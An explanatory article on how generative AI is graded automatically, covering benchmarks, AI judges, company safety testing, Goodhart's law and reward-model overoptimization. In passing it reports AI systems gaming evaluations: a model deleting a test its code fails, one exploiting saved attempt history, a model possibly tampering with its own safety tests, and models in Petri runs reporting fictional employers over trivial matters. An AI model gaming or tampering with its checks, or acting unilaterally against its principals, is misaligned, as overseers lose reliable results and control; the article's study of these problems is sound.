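# Overreliance on automated evaluation of generative AI: incentives, gaming, misread scores and safeguards

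## How machines grade generative AI

Generative AI systems produce text, computer code, images and other material on request. The most widely used are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and then write replies of their own. People can judge the replies by reading them, but new versions of the models come out faster than people can read their replies, so developers leave much of the grading to software or to other AI models. Automated evaluation means testing an AI system in this way, with little or no human review of individual answers. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for outside testers from an international network of government AI bodies, uses nearly the same definition.

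A multiple-choice exam is easy to grade against a list of correct letters. A summary of a contract is much harder to grade, because a thousand good summaries might share few phrases, while a disastrous one might differ from a good one only by a missing "not". Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) call this the Key Problem in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. One idea can be worded in many ways, and the best automated tools for telling whether two wordings mean the same thing are the models that need testing. A tester can restrict answers to forms a machine can check mechanically, let a model do the grading, or pay people to do it, but each option has drawbacks.

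In 2002, machine translation researchers introduced BLEU, which counts the short runs of words that a translation shares with human translations of the same text. ROUGE, introduced in 2004, does something similar for summaries. Both reward similar wording. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2023), a survey of two decades of such measures, cites a finding that longer summaries scored higher on ROUGE, up to a point, even when they were worse. Later measures compared numerical representations of words, so that a synonym could count as a near match. Researchers then trained models on human ratings to do the scoring. Around 2023, they began simply instructing one large language model to grade the output of another, an approach known as the AI judge and often called LLM-as-a-judge.

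### The parts of a test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. In *MKA*, for example, Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind compiled 200 professional tasks that depend on reading drawings, maps, scans and charts. In a typical task, the model receives nine files of maps and building records and must write a report on which council buildings in a city best suit solar panels.

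A model takes a test inside a "harness", which is the software, tools, prompts and limits that surround the model. In MKA, every model gets the same four tools, internet access, at most 250 turns and eight hours per task. These details can affect the score as much as the model does. Biderman and colleagues gave several models the same science questions in two common prompt styles. When the style changed, Mistral-7B, a small open model, rose from 50% to 72%, while Falcon-7B, another small open model, fell from 40% to 26%. Comparing scores from different setups can therefore rank models in the wrong order.

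The transcript is the full record of what the model wrote and did during the test, which is different from the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing models that use software tools over many steps, gives the example of a booking agent whose transcript ends with a statement that it has booked a flight. The result is whether the reservation exists in the database, so a careful test checks the database.

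Finally, a leaderboard publicly ranks AI systems by score. The testing company Artificial Analysis hosts the MKA leaderboard. The 200 tasks are private, and only ten separate samples are public, to guard against contamination, which is when test questions or answers reach a model through its training data or during the test. A ranking condenses a lot of information. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) describes developers of coding systems who see a composite score move by a few points and don't know why.

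### One bug fix, several graders

A grader is anything that turns an output into a score. Graders differ most in what they can detect, as one example shows. Anthropic's guide describes a coding task in which a login page lets people in when the password field is empty. Suppose a model is asked to fix this and explain in a few sentences what went wrong. Its patch rejects an empty field but still accepts a password made of three spaces. Its explanation reads smoothly but places the fault in the wrong part of the program.

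Grading with an answer key means comparing the output with a stored correct answer. This is fast and cheap, and it always gives the same output the same grade. But it is nearly useless for a patch, because programmers could write a working one in dozens of ways and a comparison with one stored patch would reject almost all of them. An answer key would work for a narrower question, such as which file contained the fault.

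Software tests run the code and check what happens. Anthropic's sketch has two, which check that the login refuses an empty password and a missing one. The patch passes both, but nobody wrote a test for spaces, so the tests don't catch them. The explanation doesn't affect the result because it isn't code. Testers can add other automated checks, such as scanning the patch for known kinds of fault or checking whether the security log recorded the blocked login, but these also cover only what somebody thought of beforehand.

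Developers train a scoring model on replies that people have rated or compared, so that it learns to predict those judgments. Given a request and a reply, the model returns a number. If the raters liked clear, confident explanations, the model may well give this reply a high score despite the wrong diagnosis. The score reflects tone and readability, which tests cannot measure, but it comes without reasons, and the model doesn't run any code to produce it.

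An AI judge is a general language model with written instructions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common formats. In the first, the judge receives a question and one reply, writes out its reasoning and gives a score, such as 1 to 10. In the second, it receives two replies and picks the better one. In the third, it also receives a reference answer, which helps on factual matters where the judge's knowledge may be unreliable. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), comparing pairs suits collecting preferences, while scoring one reply at a time suits tasks like giving partial credit for a student's proof, where the absolute score matters.

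The more elaborate judge in MKA receives the finished files, the model's final message, the original request and a rubric (a list of criteria written by a professional in the field). It does not receive the source files, because each criterion already states the expected value or property. It can open pages as images and run code, for example to inspect the formulas in a spreadsheet. For each criterion, it returns pass or fail, a justification and the files it relied on.

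Arithmetic does the rest. Each criterion j has a weight w from 1 to 5 and a verdict s of 1 or 0, and the task score is the weighted share that passed:

score = Σ wⱼsⱼ / Σ wⱼ

For the bug fix, a rubric might give 5 points for refusing empty passwords, 4 for naming the true cause and 1 for plain language. If the judge passes the first and third, the reply earns 6 out of 10. The judge can catch the false explanation, especially if the rubric includes the real cause. Otherwise the judge has to work out the cause itself and might accept a plausible but false explanation. It will probably miss the three spaces again unless the rubric mentions them or the judge tests them. Error rates vary by use; Singh and colleagues found that their judge disagreed with the majority of human experts on about one criterion in 26.

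Comparing outputs in pairs produces a win rate. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of work from 44 occupations, experts compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, won or tied in 47.6% of cases. How ties are counted can change the rate substantially. Four wins, two ties and four losses give 60% if a tie counts as a win and 50% if it counts as half a win.

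Pass rates involve a similar choice, because a model's output varies from one attempt to the next. If a model solves a task three times out of four, it has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and about a 42% chance of succeeding all three times. Anthropic recommends the first measure for tools where one good answer is enough and the second for products that customers expect to work every time. Both are valid, but readers can't interpret a pass rate without knowing which one was used.

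### When one model probes another

A fixed list of questions is often too rigid for safety testing, which examines what a model will do under pressure or temptation. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool that automates the whole conversation. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short, plain-language description of the situation to explore. An auditor model then acts out the situation with the model under test. It invents users, supplies fake tools and their results, and can go back and try a different approach. A judge model scores the finished transcript on qualities such as deception or flattery, and people read the most worrying transcripts.

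In the login example, the auditor might play a manager who wants the model to fix the security hole quietly and tell customers it never existed. The judge then scores whether the model lies to the customers, and it hardly matters whether the patch works.

Anthropic's pilot of Petri ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models, far more conversation than a small team could stage by hand. Its developers describe the resulting numbers as "inherently reductive", and one of their findings shows why. Some models tried to report their fictional employers for wrongdoing even when the employers were only putting sugar in candy. Varying the scenes suggested that the models were doing something closer to following a familiar plot than acting on conscience, so a bare count of the reports would have been misleading. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 and has since handed development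 to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that the tool does not depend on any AI company. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* now comes with more than 170 ready-made scenarios.

### People as graders

A security engineer reading the bug fix might try the three spaces out of habit, and would have a fair chance of spotting the wrong explanation. The main advantage of human grading is that a competent person can notice a fault that nobody listed. Gehrmann and colleagues describe one careful procedure in which people caught kinds of error that automated measures had missed. It took 20 to 30 minutes and cost about $30 for each 300-word text. For some subjects, testers have continued to use only human graders. *Dimensions of Generative AI Evaluation Design* (Dow, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) looked at three evaluations of whether AI could help with biological attacks, and all three relied on human experts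 for scoring.

Expert grading is slow, though. In GDPval, each comparison took an expert more than an hour on average. The design called for nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model, which at an hour apiece is nearly a working year for one person. The MKA judge graded each model on 14,284 criteria. Automated tests can also run after every change to a product, before any user sees it. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, recommends them particularly to organizations short of time, expertise or money, but warns that they cannot serve every purpose.

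Sample size is another argument for automated grading. Gehrmann and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting a one-point difference between translation systems on a 100-point scale would take 10,000 perfect human judgments, but the typical human study covers about 100 texts. A consistent but imperfect automated measure may therefore do better than a few good readers.

Human graders also disagree with one another, sometimes badly. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), a study of a model for German tax questions, three graders with a background in tax law agreed fully on only 3 of 20 statements. The automated grader's scores were close to their average, which the study presents as grounds for trusting it. That seems generous, because the average of three people who disagree this much is a poor standard. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) found that human and automated scores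 on business cases fell within ten percentage points of each other 40% of the time, compared with 46.7% for pairs of human graders. In GDPval, experts agreed with one another 71% of the time and with OpenAI's trained grader 66% of the time.

Human graders agree almost unanimously on other material. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), three people marking answers reached an agreement coefficient of 0.949, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.367 for the tax graders. On MKA's criteria, human experts agreed 99.8% of the time. Much of the difference comes from how much was decided before grading began. An MKA expert spent three to eight hours on each task, gathering the files, solving it and writing the criteria, so the hard judgments were already in the rubric when anyone graded a reply. This kind of automation moves human judgment to an earlier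 stage. If the rubric leaves out something important, the human graders and the machine can agree perfectly and all miss it.

### Wrong scores and misread scores

Every score is a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the quality one cares about. For example, passing two login tests stands in for a secure login. Construct validity is how well a test measures the concept it claims to measure, and it can be weak even when the grader makes no mistakes. NAAIMES warns that deciding to automate pushes testers toward measuring whatever a machine can score easily rather than what they wanted to know.

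Gaming, the pattern Goodhart's law describes, means raising a score without raising the quality it is meant to measure. A developer can game a benchmark by testing several setups and reporting only the highest score. A model can also game a test, for example by deleting one that its code fails. When a model does this during a test, it is cheating, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

A score can also be wrong without any gaming. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing published research. A researcher then found that the grader was rejecting "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some results were impossible to reproduce exactly. After repairs, and in a less restrictive setup, the score was 95%, though the new setup accounts for some of the gain. Errors can also inflate scores.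 In some internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage from the saved history of earlier attempts at the same task.

People also misread correct scores. Singh and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on GDPval, whose tasks include slide decks and scanned documents, without the tool that lets the model look at images. The score barely changed, from 88.1% to 88.2%, because the model could get what it needed from text and spreadsheets. Both scores were correct, but neither was evidence that the model could read a blueprint. Safety scores can be misread in the same way. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues point out in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) that a test can measure how often a system produces false statements, but whether people are deceived depends on who uses it and in what setting.

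Evaluators can fix a wrong score by repairing the grader or the task, and they usually find the fault by reading transcripts. Debugging doesn't help when a score has been misread, which requires a narrower claim or another kind of test.

Overreliance is giving a score more weight in a decision than its demonstrated validity supports, so it depends on the decision as much as on the test. The two login tests are good enough for a developer to reject patches that plainly fail. Releasing the login page to a bank's customers because it passed both tests is overreliance, since entering three spaces still gets someone in.

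## Company documents and surveys on why testing is automated

OpenAI uses rules called the Preparedness Framework to decide whether a new model is too dangerous to release. The rules focus on three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced a revision of the rules that April, says that OpenAI automated more of its testing to keep up with a "faster cadence" of model improvements, some of which did not need a major new training run. Experts would still carry out "deep dives" to make sure that the automated tests measured the right things.

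OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires automated tests of every model it covers before release. Each test measures a proxy for a dangerous ability, and OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest that the model may have that ability. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold for a dangerous ability, conclude that it hasn't and recommend no further action, or ask for a deep dive. A deep dive may include experts trying to get dangerous help from the model, laboratory studies, or an assessment by an outside organization.

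The expert check is therefore optional for any single release, and the group may clear a model without one if all the automated scores stay low. A faulty proxy would do the most damage in this situation, because a test that misses a dangerous ability gives a low score, which makes the expert check look unnecessary. OpenAI partly guards against this by testing versions of the model that rarely refuse requests, treating the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what users might later get out of the model, and letting the group consider how sound the tests are. But when the scores are low, someone in the group still has to doubt them for an expert check to happen.

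### Shorter testing periods

Four days before OpenAI's announcement, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's staff and outside groups now had days to test a new model, down from months, according to eight people familiar with the testing. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months. OpenAI replied that it had shortened the timetable by making its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation.

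In the framework, faster releases create a need for automated tests, while in the reply to the newspaper, automated tests make faster releases possible. Both explanations are probably true. A company that can test a model in days has less reason to wait months to release it, and once it releases models faster, it can't easily go back to slower testing methods.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), an article in Fortune, quotes critics who blamed competition. One of them, Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said that competitive pressure governed the company's decisions more than safety did. He and others objected mainly to a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a risky model without comparable safeguards, and to the removal of persuasion from the list of dangers. Their remarks are weak evidence about automated tests in particular.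 The article gives stronger evidence when it reports that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that week without any safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced. The company still decided which models needed a published account of their tests, however quick those tests had become.

Outside testers sometimes get more than a few days. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, recorded its observations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 on September 23, nearly seven weeks before the release on November 9. METR tested an early version of the model under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. METR didn't rely on test scores alone, and based its main conclusion on one research task, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a researcher.

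### Time pressure and worn-out tests

Developers publish a report called a system card with most major models, describing how they tested the model and what risks they found. In its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic was unusually open about its tight schedule. Engineers used the model to debug the software that would test it, analyze the results and fix problems "under time pressure". Anthropic recognized that a model with harmful goals could tamper with the tests meant to expose them. It judged this risk small, partly because it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. That reasoning is somewhat circular if the evidence comes from tests that the model helped to repair. Anthropic's other reason, that its usual training is unlikely to produce such goals, isn't circular in this way. The company also warned that, if schedules stay this tight, teams may accept changes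 to the test code that they don't fully understand.

Release schedules have stayed tight. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, published the system card for version 5.1 on September 1 and released version 5.2 on November 9, leaving gaps of twelve weeks and about ten weeks. Human grading for one benchmark could fit into a gap that long. The expert comparisons in GDPval, for example, would occupy ten people for about five weeks per model. But a system card now reports dozens of benchmarks.

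Testers call a benchmark saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can't distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, when it had 30 attempts at each, and Anthropic concluded that its existing cyber benchmarks could no longer track progress. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the same problem with the company's standard tests for forbidden content. OpenAI replaced them with harder tests built around conversations that earlier models had handled badly. For mental health, it replaced fixed dialogues with simulated users who react to what the model writes.

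OpenAI was replacing one automated test with another, but a company can also return to human judgment when a benchmark saturates. Anthropic takes extra precautions with any model that could fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Benchmark scores used to be low enough to rule this out. Opus 4.6 scored too high for that, so Anthropic relied mainly on general impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could do the whole job with current or near-future tools, though some thought it would come close if the tools were powerful enough. The respondents were not independent, since they work for the company selling the model, but they could consider long, messy projects that the benchmarks left out.

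A company can also decide that a score means too little to act on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a test in which the model runs online influence campaigns. A version without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher level of risk. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the people being influenced were simulated. These are good reasons to doubt the alarming score, but they would also apply to a reassuring score on the same test.

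The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards at length, writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Anthropic's risk ratings are still "a function of vibes". He thinks the company mostly decides well, but he wants to know how high a biology score would have had to be to change its decision. If he is right, the scores inform these ratings but don't determine them, and outsiders can't tell how much the scores count.

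### What grading costs

At an illustrative $60 an hour, paying experts to make the comparisons that GDPval calls for would cost about $120,000 per model. In *Order in the Evaluation Court*, a January 2026 study, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues had three language models read 14,171 research papers and answer questions about each one. They put the total cost at about $50, or roughly a third of a cent per paper. Answering factual questions about a paper is easier than grading professional work, but the cost gap is so large that even a much more careful AI judge would be far cheaper than an expert.

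Agents are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Testing them costs more because each attempt uses a lot of computing before grading begins. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts by nine models across nine benchmarks, which is under $2 an attempt and about $4,400 a model.

These figures leave out the cost of building the test. For MKA, experts spent a total of 600 to 1,600 hours preparing the tasks before the first model was tested. The developer pays for those hours once and can reuse the tasks on every later model.

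Companies sometimes automate testing for reasons other than saving money. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of AI chip time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety training on almost any subject. Even at an illustrative dollar an hour, that would cost more than $700,000. Human experts and outside testers also looked for weaknesses, so OpenAI presumably ran the automated searches mainly to find weaknesses that people would miss, not to make testing cheaper.

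### Why a higher number pays

Developers use test scores to sell their models. The first few sentences of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the post that launched the model, give scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 99% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) opens by claiming that Fable 5 leads on nearly all tested benchmarks, and it gives the price a few paragraphs later. A perfect score makes good publicity but is nearly useless as a measurement. Anthropic, for example, stopped learning anything from Cybench once its model got close to 100%.

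This gives developers a reason to prefer tests that produce a number, and whatever raises that number. OpenAI's card shows how little a higher score can mean. HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, awards points for each useful thing an answer contains, so longer answers tend to score higher. OpenAI therefore adjusts the scores for length. An answer of L characters loses 2.99 × (L − 2,000) / 500 points, and answers under 2,000 characters gain points by the same formula. GPT-5.1 wrote 4,222 characters on average and scored 64.2 before the adjustment, the highest of the eight models in OpenAI's comparison. The adjustment lowered its score by 13.3 points to 50.9, the lowest of the eight.

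On MCP-Atlas, a test of using software tools, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 59.5% at the highest effort setting and 62.7% at the next one down. Anthropic put the lower score in its main results table, where it is below the 62.3% scored by the model's predecessor, Opus 4.5. The higher score would have been the best in the table, but Anthropic gave it only in a footnote. So developers don't always act on the incentive to highlight their best score, although some have entered several versions of a model on public leaderboards and published only the best result.

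How far customers act on the scores is harder to establish. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people who had used benchmarks in their work or had decided against them. Academics generally accepted public benchmarks as a measure of research progress. People who built products or worked on policy used them to get a rough idea of which model was better, but often found them insufficient for important decisions. Nineteen interviews are too few to show how common either attitude is, but they suggest that a high score is more likely to get a model onto a buyer's shortlist than to decide the purchase. There is even less evidence about investors, because they also see revenue and customer numbers, and a launch post doesn't show which figures persuaded them.

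### What practitioners and researchers do

Teams that build products on these models still depend heavily on people for evaluation. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and included 20 detailed case studies of agents in real use. About 74% relied mainly on human evaluation and about half used AI judges, so some teams did both. The respondents volunteered and described their own habits, which may make their checking look more careful than it is. The result is still plausible, because a team with one product for one kind of customer can find somebody who knows what a good answer looks like, while the developer of a general model would need such a person for every subject users might raise.

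Published research gives a longer view, because papers describe their methods and go back many years. Yang and colleagues took their 14,171 papers from four language technology conferences held between 2020 and 2025. The three models answered four yes-or-no questions about each paper, including whether it used an AI judge and whether people evaluated the output. The researchers settled disagreements by majority vote and had a fourth model check the results. Eleven human researchers then read 110 of the papers. They agreed with the models' final answer 95% of the time on whether a paper used an AI judge, but only 77% on whether it was about generating language. After removing doubtful cases, Yang and colleagues analyzed 3,334 papers.

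AI judges spread quickly but unevenly after 2023. By 2025, more than 40% of papers on dialogue systems used them, while only 31 machine translation papers had used them in the six years studied. In dialogue and summarization, human evaluation became less common between 2024 and 2025 as the use of AI judges grew, which suggests that some researchers were replacing human evaluators with AI.

Yang and colleagues report that fewer than 8% of the 3,334 papers they studied compared an AI judge with human graders. Many of those papers never used an AI judge, so the figure doesn't mean that more than nine in ten AI judges went unchecked. Of the 433 papers that used both an AI judge and human graders, 254 (59%) compared the two. The other 179 didn't, although the comparison would have taken very little extra work. The rate among all papers with AI judges must be lower than 59%, because papers that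 used an AI judge without human graders couldn't make the comparison. Some of those papers may have relied on earlier studies that tested the same judge.

Where researchers compared AI judges with people, agreement was moderate. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the average correlation for overall quality ranged from 0.47 to 0.71, depending on the statistic. For fluency it was about 0.35. People and AI judges also often rated different qualities. In dialogue research, people tended to rate whether a reply was natural and appropriate, while AI judges more often rated whether it was helpful and harmless. Yang and colleagues conclude that AI judges are not simply a cheaper substitute for people. They recommend using AI judges to check things like format and instruction-following, and people to assess qualities like creativity and safety.

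### Reasons other than speed

OpenAI said it automated testing for speed, and Anthropic admitted it was under time pressure. But developers would have good reasons to automate even if they released one model a year.

Some problems are too rare for people to find by reading. To predict how GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the GPT-5.6 family, would behave, OpenAI had it write a new final reply to each of a set of past ChatGPT conversations, then used software to label the replies. OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 would break its policy on harassment. A person reading one reply every 30 seconds would need more than 800 hours to read 100,000 replies, and would find about nine violations. OpenAI cautions that its labels may be imprecise for behavior this rare, but a sample small enough for people to review would probably contain no cases at all.

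The need to repeat tests is another reason to automate them. Results vary between attempts, so a single run could easily miss the true average by several points. Opus 4.6 scored 65.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks done by typing commands to a computer. If the attempts are independent, the standard error of a pass rate p over n attempts is at most √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 5 points for one run through the 89 tasks. That is nearly as much as the 5.6 points that separate Opus 4.6 from Opus 4.5. Anthropic ran every task 15 times, which lowers the figure to about 1.3 points, but few companies would pay people to grade all 1,335 attempts.

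Qualified graders are also scarce, and better models make the shortage worse. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of a trial in which teams of specialists worked on hard biology problems with Mythos 5.2. Expert graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with Opus 5.5. Few people can judge three weeks of specialist work. Anthropic still used human graders, and the trial revealed faults that a checklist might easily miss, such as citing research only superficially connected to the problem. Companies seem to reserve their experts for the questions where a wrong answer would be most dangerous and automate the rest, which is sensible if they have identified those questions correctly.

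Speed and cost are also hard to separate as reasons for automating. If an automated grader costs F to build and c to run on each model, and grading by hand costs h per model, automation becomes cheaper once the number of models exceeds F / (h − c). For example, a grader that takes 1,000 hours of expert time to build and saves 300 hours on each model has saved more time than it took to build by the fourth model. A company that releases a model every ten weeks reaches that point in well under a year, while one that releases a model every year reaches it in the fourth year. Frequent releases therefore make automation both more economical and more urgent, and an executive could truthfully give either reason. Asking more practitioners wouldn't settle which one matters more, because most of them probably feel both.

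Research papers offer a partial test of whether the race to release products explains automated testing, since academics have conference deadlines but no product launches. Nearly all of the papers that Yang and colleagues studied used some automated measure. In question answering, human evaluation had been declining since 2021, two years before AI judges became popular. Answers there are usually short, so researchers can compare them with a stored key. Cheap and easy scoring was apparently enough to reduce human evaluation in that field, without pressure to release products.

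## Theories of why a score stops measuring what it should

In the early 1970s, central banks in several countries tried to control inflation by steering another quantity that had moved in step with it. In most cases the link broke once the banks made that quantity a target. The economist Charles Goodhart generalized from this in 1975, writing that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when somebody puts pressure on it to control something. Most people now know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Thomas and Uminsky (2020), who recount this history in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, add that training an AI model means optimizing a measure as far as possible, so the measure is a target from the start.

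Campbell's law, which the psychologist Donald Campbell formulated in the same decade, holds that the more weight an indicator carries in decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will also distort the activity it measures. Both happened in England's health service in the 2000s. Under pressure to meet targets for emergency waiting times, some hospitals canceled planned operations to free up staff, or left patients queuing in ambulances. Official figures showed that 90% of patients waited less than four hours, but in a survey only 69% reported waiting less than four hours.

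Both laws are rules of thumb. They don't specify how much pressure on a score it takes to cause damage or how severe the damage will be, and they don't distinguish accidents from deliberate gaming.

### Four ways a proxy fails

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart can arise from noise alone. If a score equals true quality plus random error, the highest scorers will tend to be both good and lucky. A developer who tests ten versions of a model and keeps the top scorer should expect it to do worse on a second run. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest of the four types of Goodhart effect to beat. Both are right, because nobody can remove all the noise from a test, but anyone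 who knows roughly how much there is can discount the score accordingly.

In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks quality over its usual range but not beyond it. Among ordinary answers to medical questions, the longer ones may well contain more useful advice. A model that learns to write ever longer answers eventually exceeds the lengths at which anyone has checked whether this holds. This failure is harder to anticipate than noise, because the data that would reveal it don't exist until somebody has pushed the score that far.

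Causal Goodhart happens when somebody raises a score by means that don't improve the quality it is supposed to measure. Teachers can do this by drilling pupils in test-taking, and AI developers can do it by training a model on questions that look like the benchmark's. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, estimated how much this matters in mathematics. They compared a small open model with several versions of it that other researchers had trained further to reason better. In the published results, these versions beat the original by 27 points on average. The gap almost vanished when Wang and Heckel gave every model, including the original, the same extra training on the test itself, using one solved example and the remaining questions without their answers. This suggests that most of the apparent improvement in reasoning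 was familiarity with the task, though versions that had learned from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept a lead.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another party whose goals differ from those of the people relying on the score. A developer who knows which leaderboard customers read can tune a model to do well on it, and a model tasked with passing a software test can delete the test. Manheim and Garrabrant compare one form of this to a story from colonial India, possibly a legend, in which officials paid a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

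A forum post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that noise doesn't seem to be what the original law was about, and that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful. The first objection is historically fair, since the central banks' problem wasn't random error. But noise and gaming can look identical on a leaderboard, and they need different remedies. Rerunning the test corrects for noise, but a model that has learned to exploit the grader will exploit it again.

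### Picking the best of ten

The cost of noise is easy to calculate. Suppose a developer has n versions of a model, all equally good, and each version's score is the true quality q plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. If the developer publishes only the highest score, its expected value is

q + mₙσ

where mₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. That is 0.56 for two versions, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The first few extra versions therefore do most of the damage.

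A single run of Terminal-Bench has a standard error of about 5 points, so the highest score among ten equally good versions would overstate that version's quality by nearly 8 points, more than the gap between Opus 4.6 and its predecessor. With 15 runs per task, the overstatement would fall to about 2 points. It also shrinks if the versions' errors are correlated, for instance because the same questions are easy for all of them: a correlation of ρ multiplies it by √(1 − ρ).

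Real versions differ in quality as well as luck. If quality varies with standard deviation τ around an average μ, the expected quality of a version that scores s is

μ + (s − μ) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

With τ at 3 points and σ at 5, the winner of ten versions would score about 9 points above the average version but be only about 2.4 points better. The developer was still right to pick the winner, since no other version has a higher expected quality. The mistake is to publish the winning score as an estimate of what the model can do. A fresh run of the chosen version gives an unbiased estimate and is easy to do with an automated test.

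### Pushing a scoring model too far

In this arithmetic, a higher score always means higher expected quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that this can fail when the grader is a trained scoring model. They wanted to know how far developers can optimize a language model for higher scores before people start to like its replies less. Asking people would have cost too much, so they used a large scoring model instead. It judged 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers trained smaller scoring models on most of these judgments. They then optimized a language model against a small scoring model and tracked how the large one scored the results.

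They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n replies and the small scoring model picks its favorite. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes to earn higher scores. The researchers measured how far the replies had moved from the original model's with a statistic called the KL divergence, and wrote d for its square root. The large model's score R followed two simple formulas:

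best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α represents the early gain and β how quickly overoptimization reduces it. The first curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, it peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 replies. Picking from more replies makes the result worse, but the small model's score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that score would not see the decline.

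Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger scoring models and more training data both delayed the decline, although scoring models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A penalty for straying from the original model worked no better than stopping early. Under some simplifying assumptions, retraining the scoring model on fresh judgments along the way should help.

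Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the optimized replies no longer resembled those the scoring model was trained on, because normally distributed noise can't explain a curve that turns down. They saw no adversarial Goodhart and didn't expect to, because language models of that generation were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately. They warned that their formulas might no longer hold once models could. The experiment also left out any difference between what people choose and what they want, because it defined the large scoring model's scores as correct.

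In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the score further does nothing for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the form depends on how often very large errors in the score occur. For example, if a grader has a rare bug that gives full marks to nonsense, the bug will hardly matter among ten attempts, but among ten million the top scores may all be nonsense. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this work to errors that are not independent of the goal.

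Developers have trained many reasoning models on answers that a program can check without a scoring model, but such a program is still a proxy. In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, the programmer Dan Luu describes leaving an AI agent to work for a month on software that searches text for patterns, with instructions not to tailor the software to the benchmark. The result was 1.4 times as fast as a leading rival on a broad set of speed tests. On tests that the agent had not used, it was ten times slower, and some cases took so long that Luu gave up waiting. The speed carried over moderately better when Luu told the agent that a hidden benchmark would judge its work. In this one informal experiment, broad coverage was not enough to protect the benchmark.

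### Effort that nobody measures

An accurate score can also do harm. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied how to pay someone who has several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. If the worker has to divide their time between the tasks, a stronger reward for the measured ones draws effort away from the rest. When the unmeasured work is essential, it may be best to pay no bonus for the measured work.

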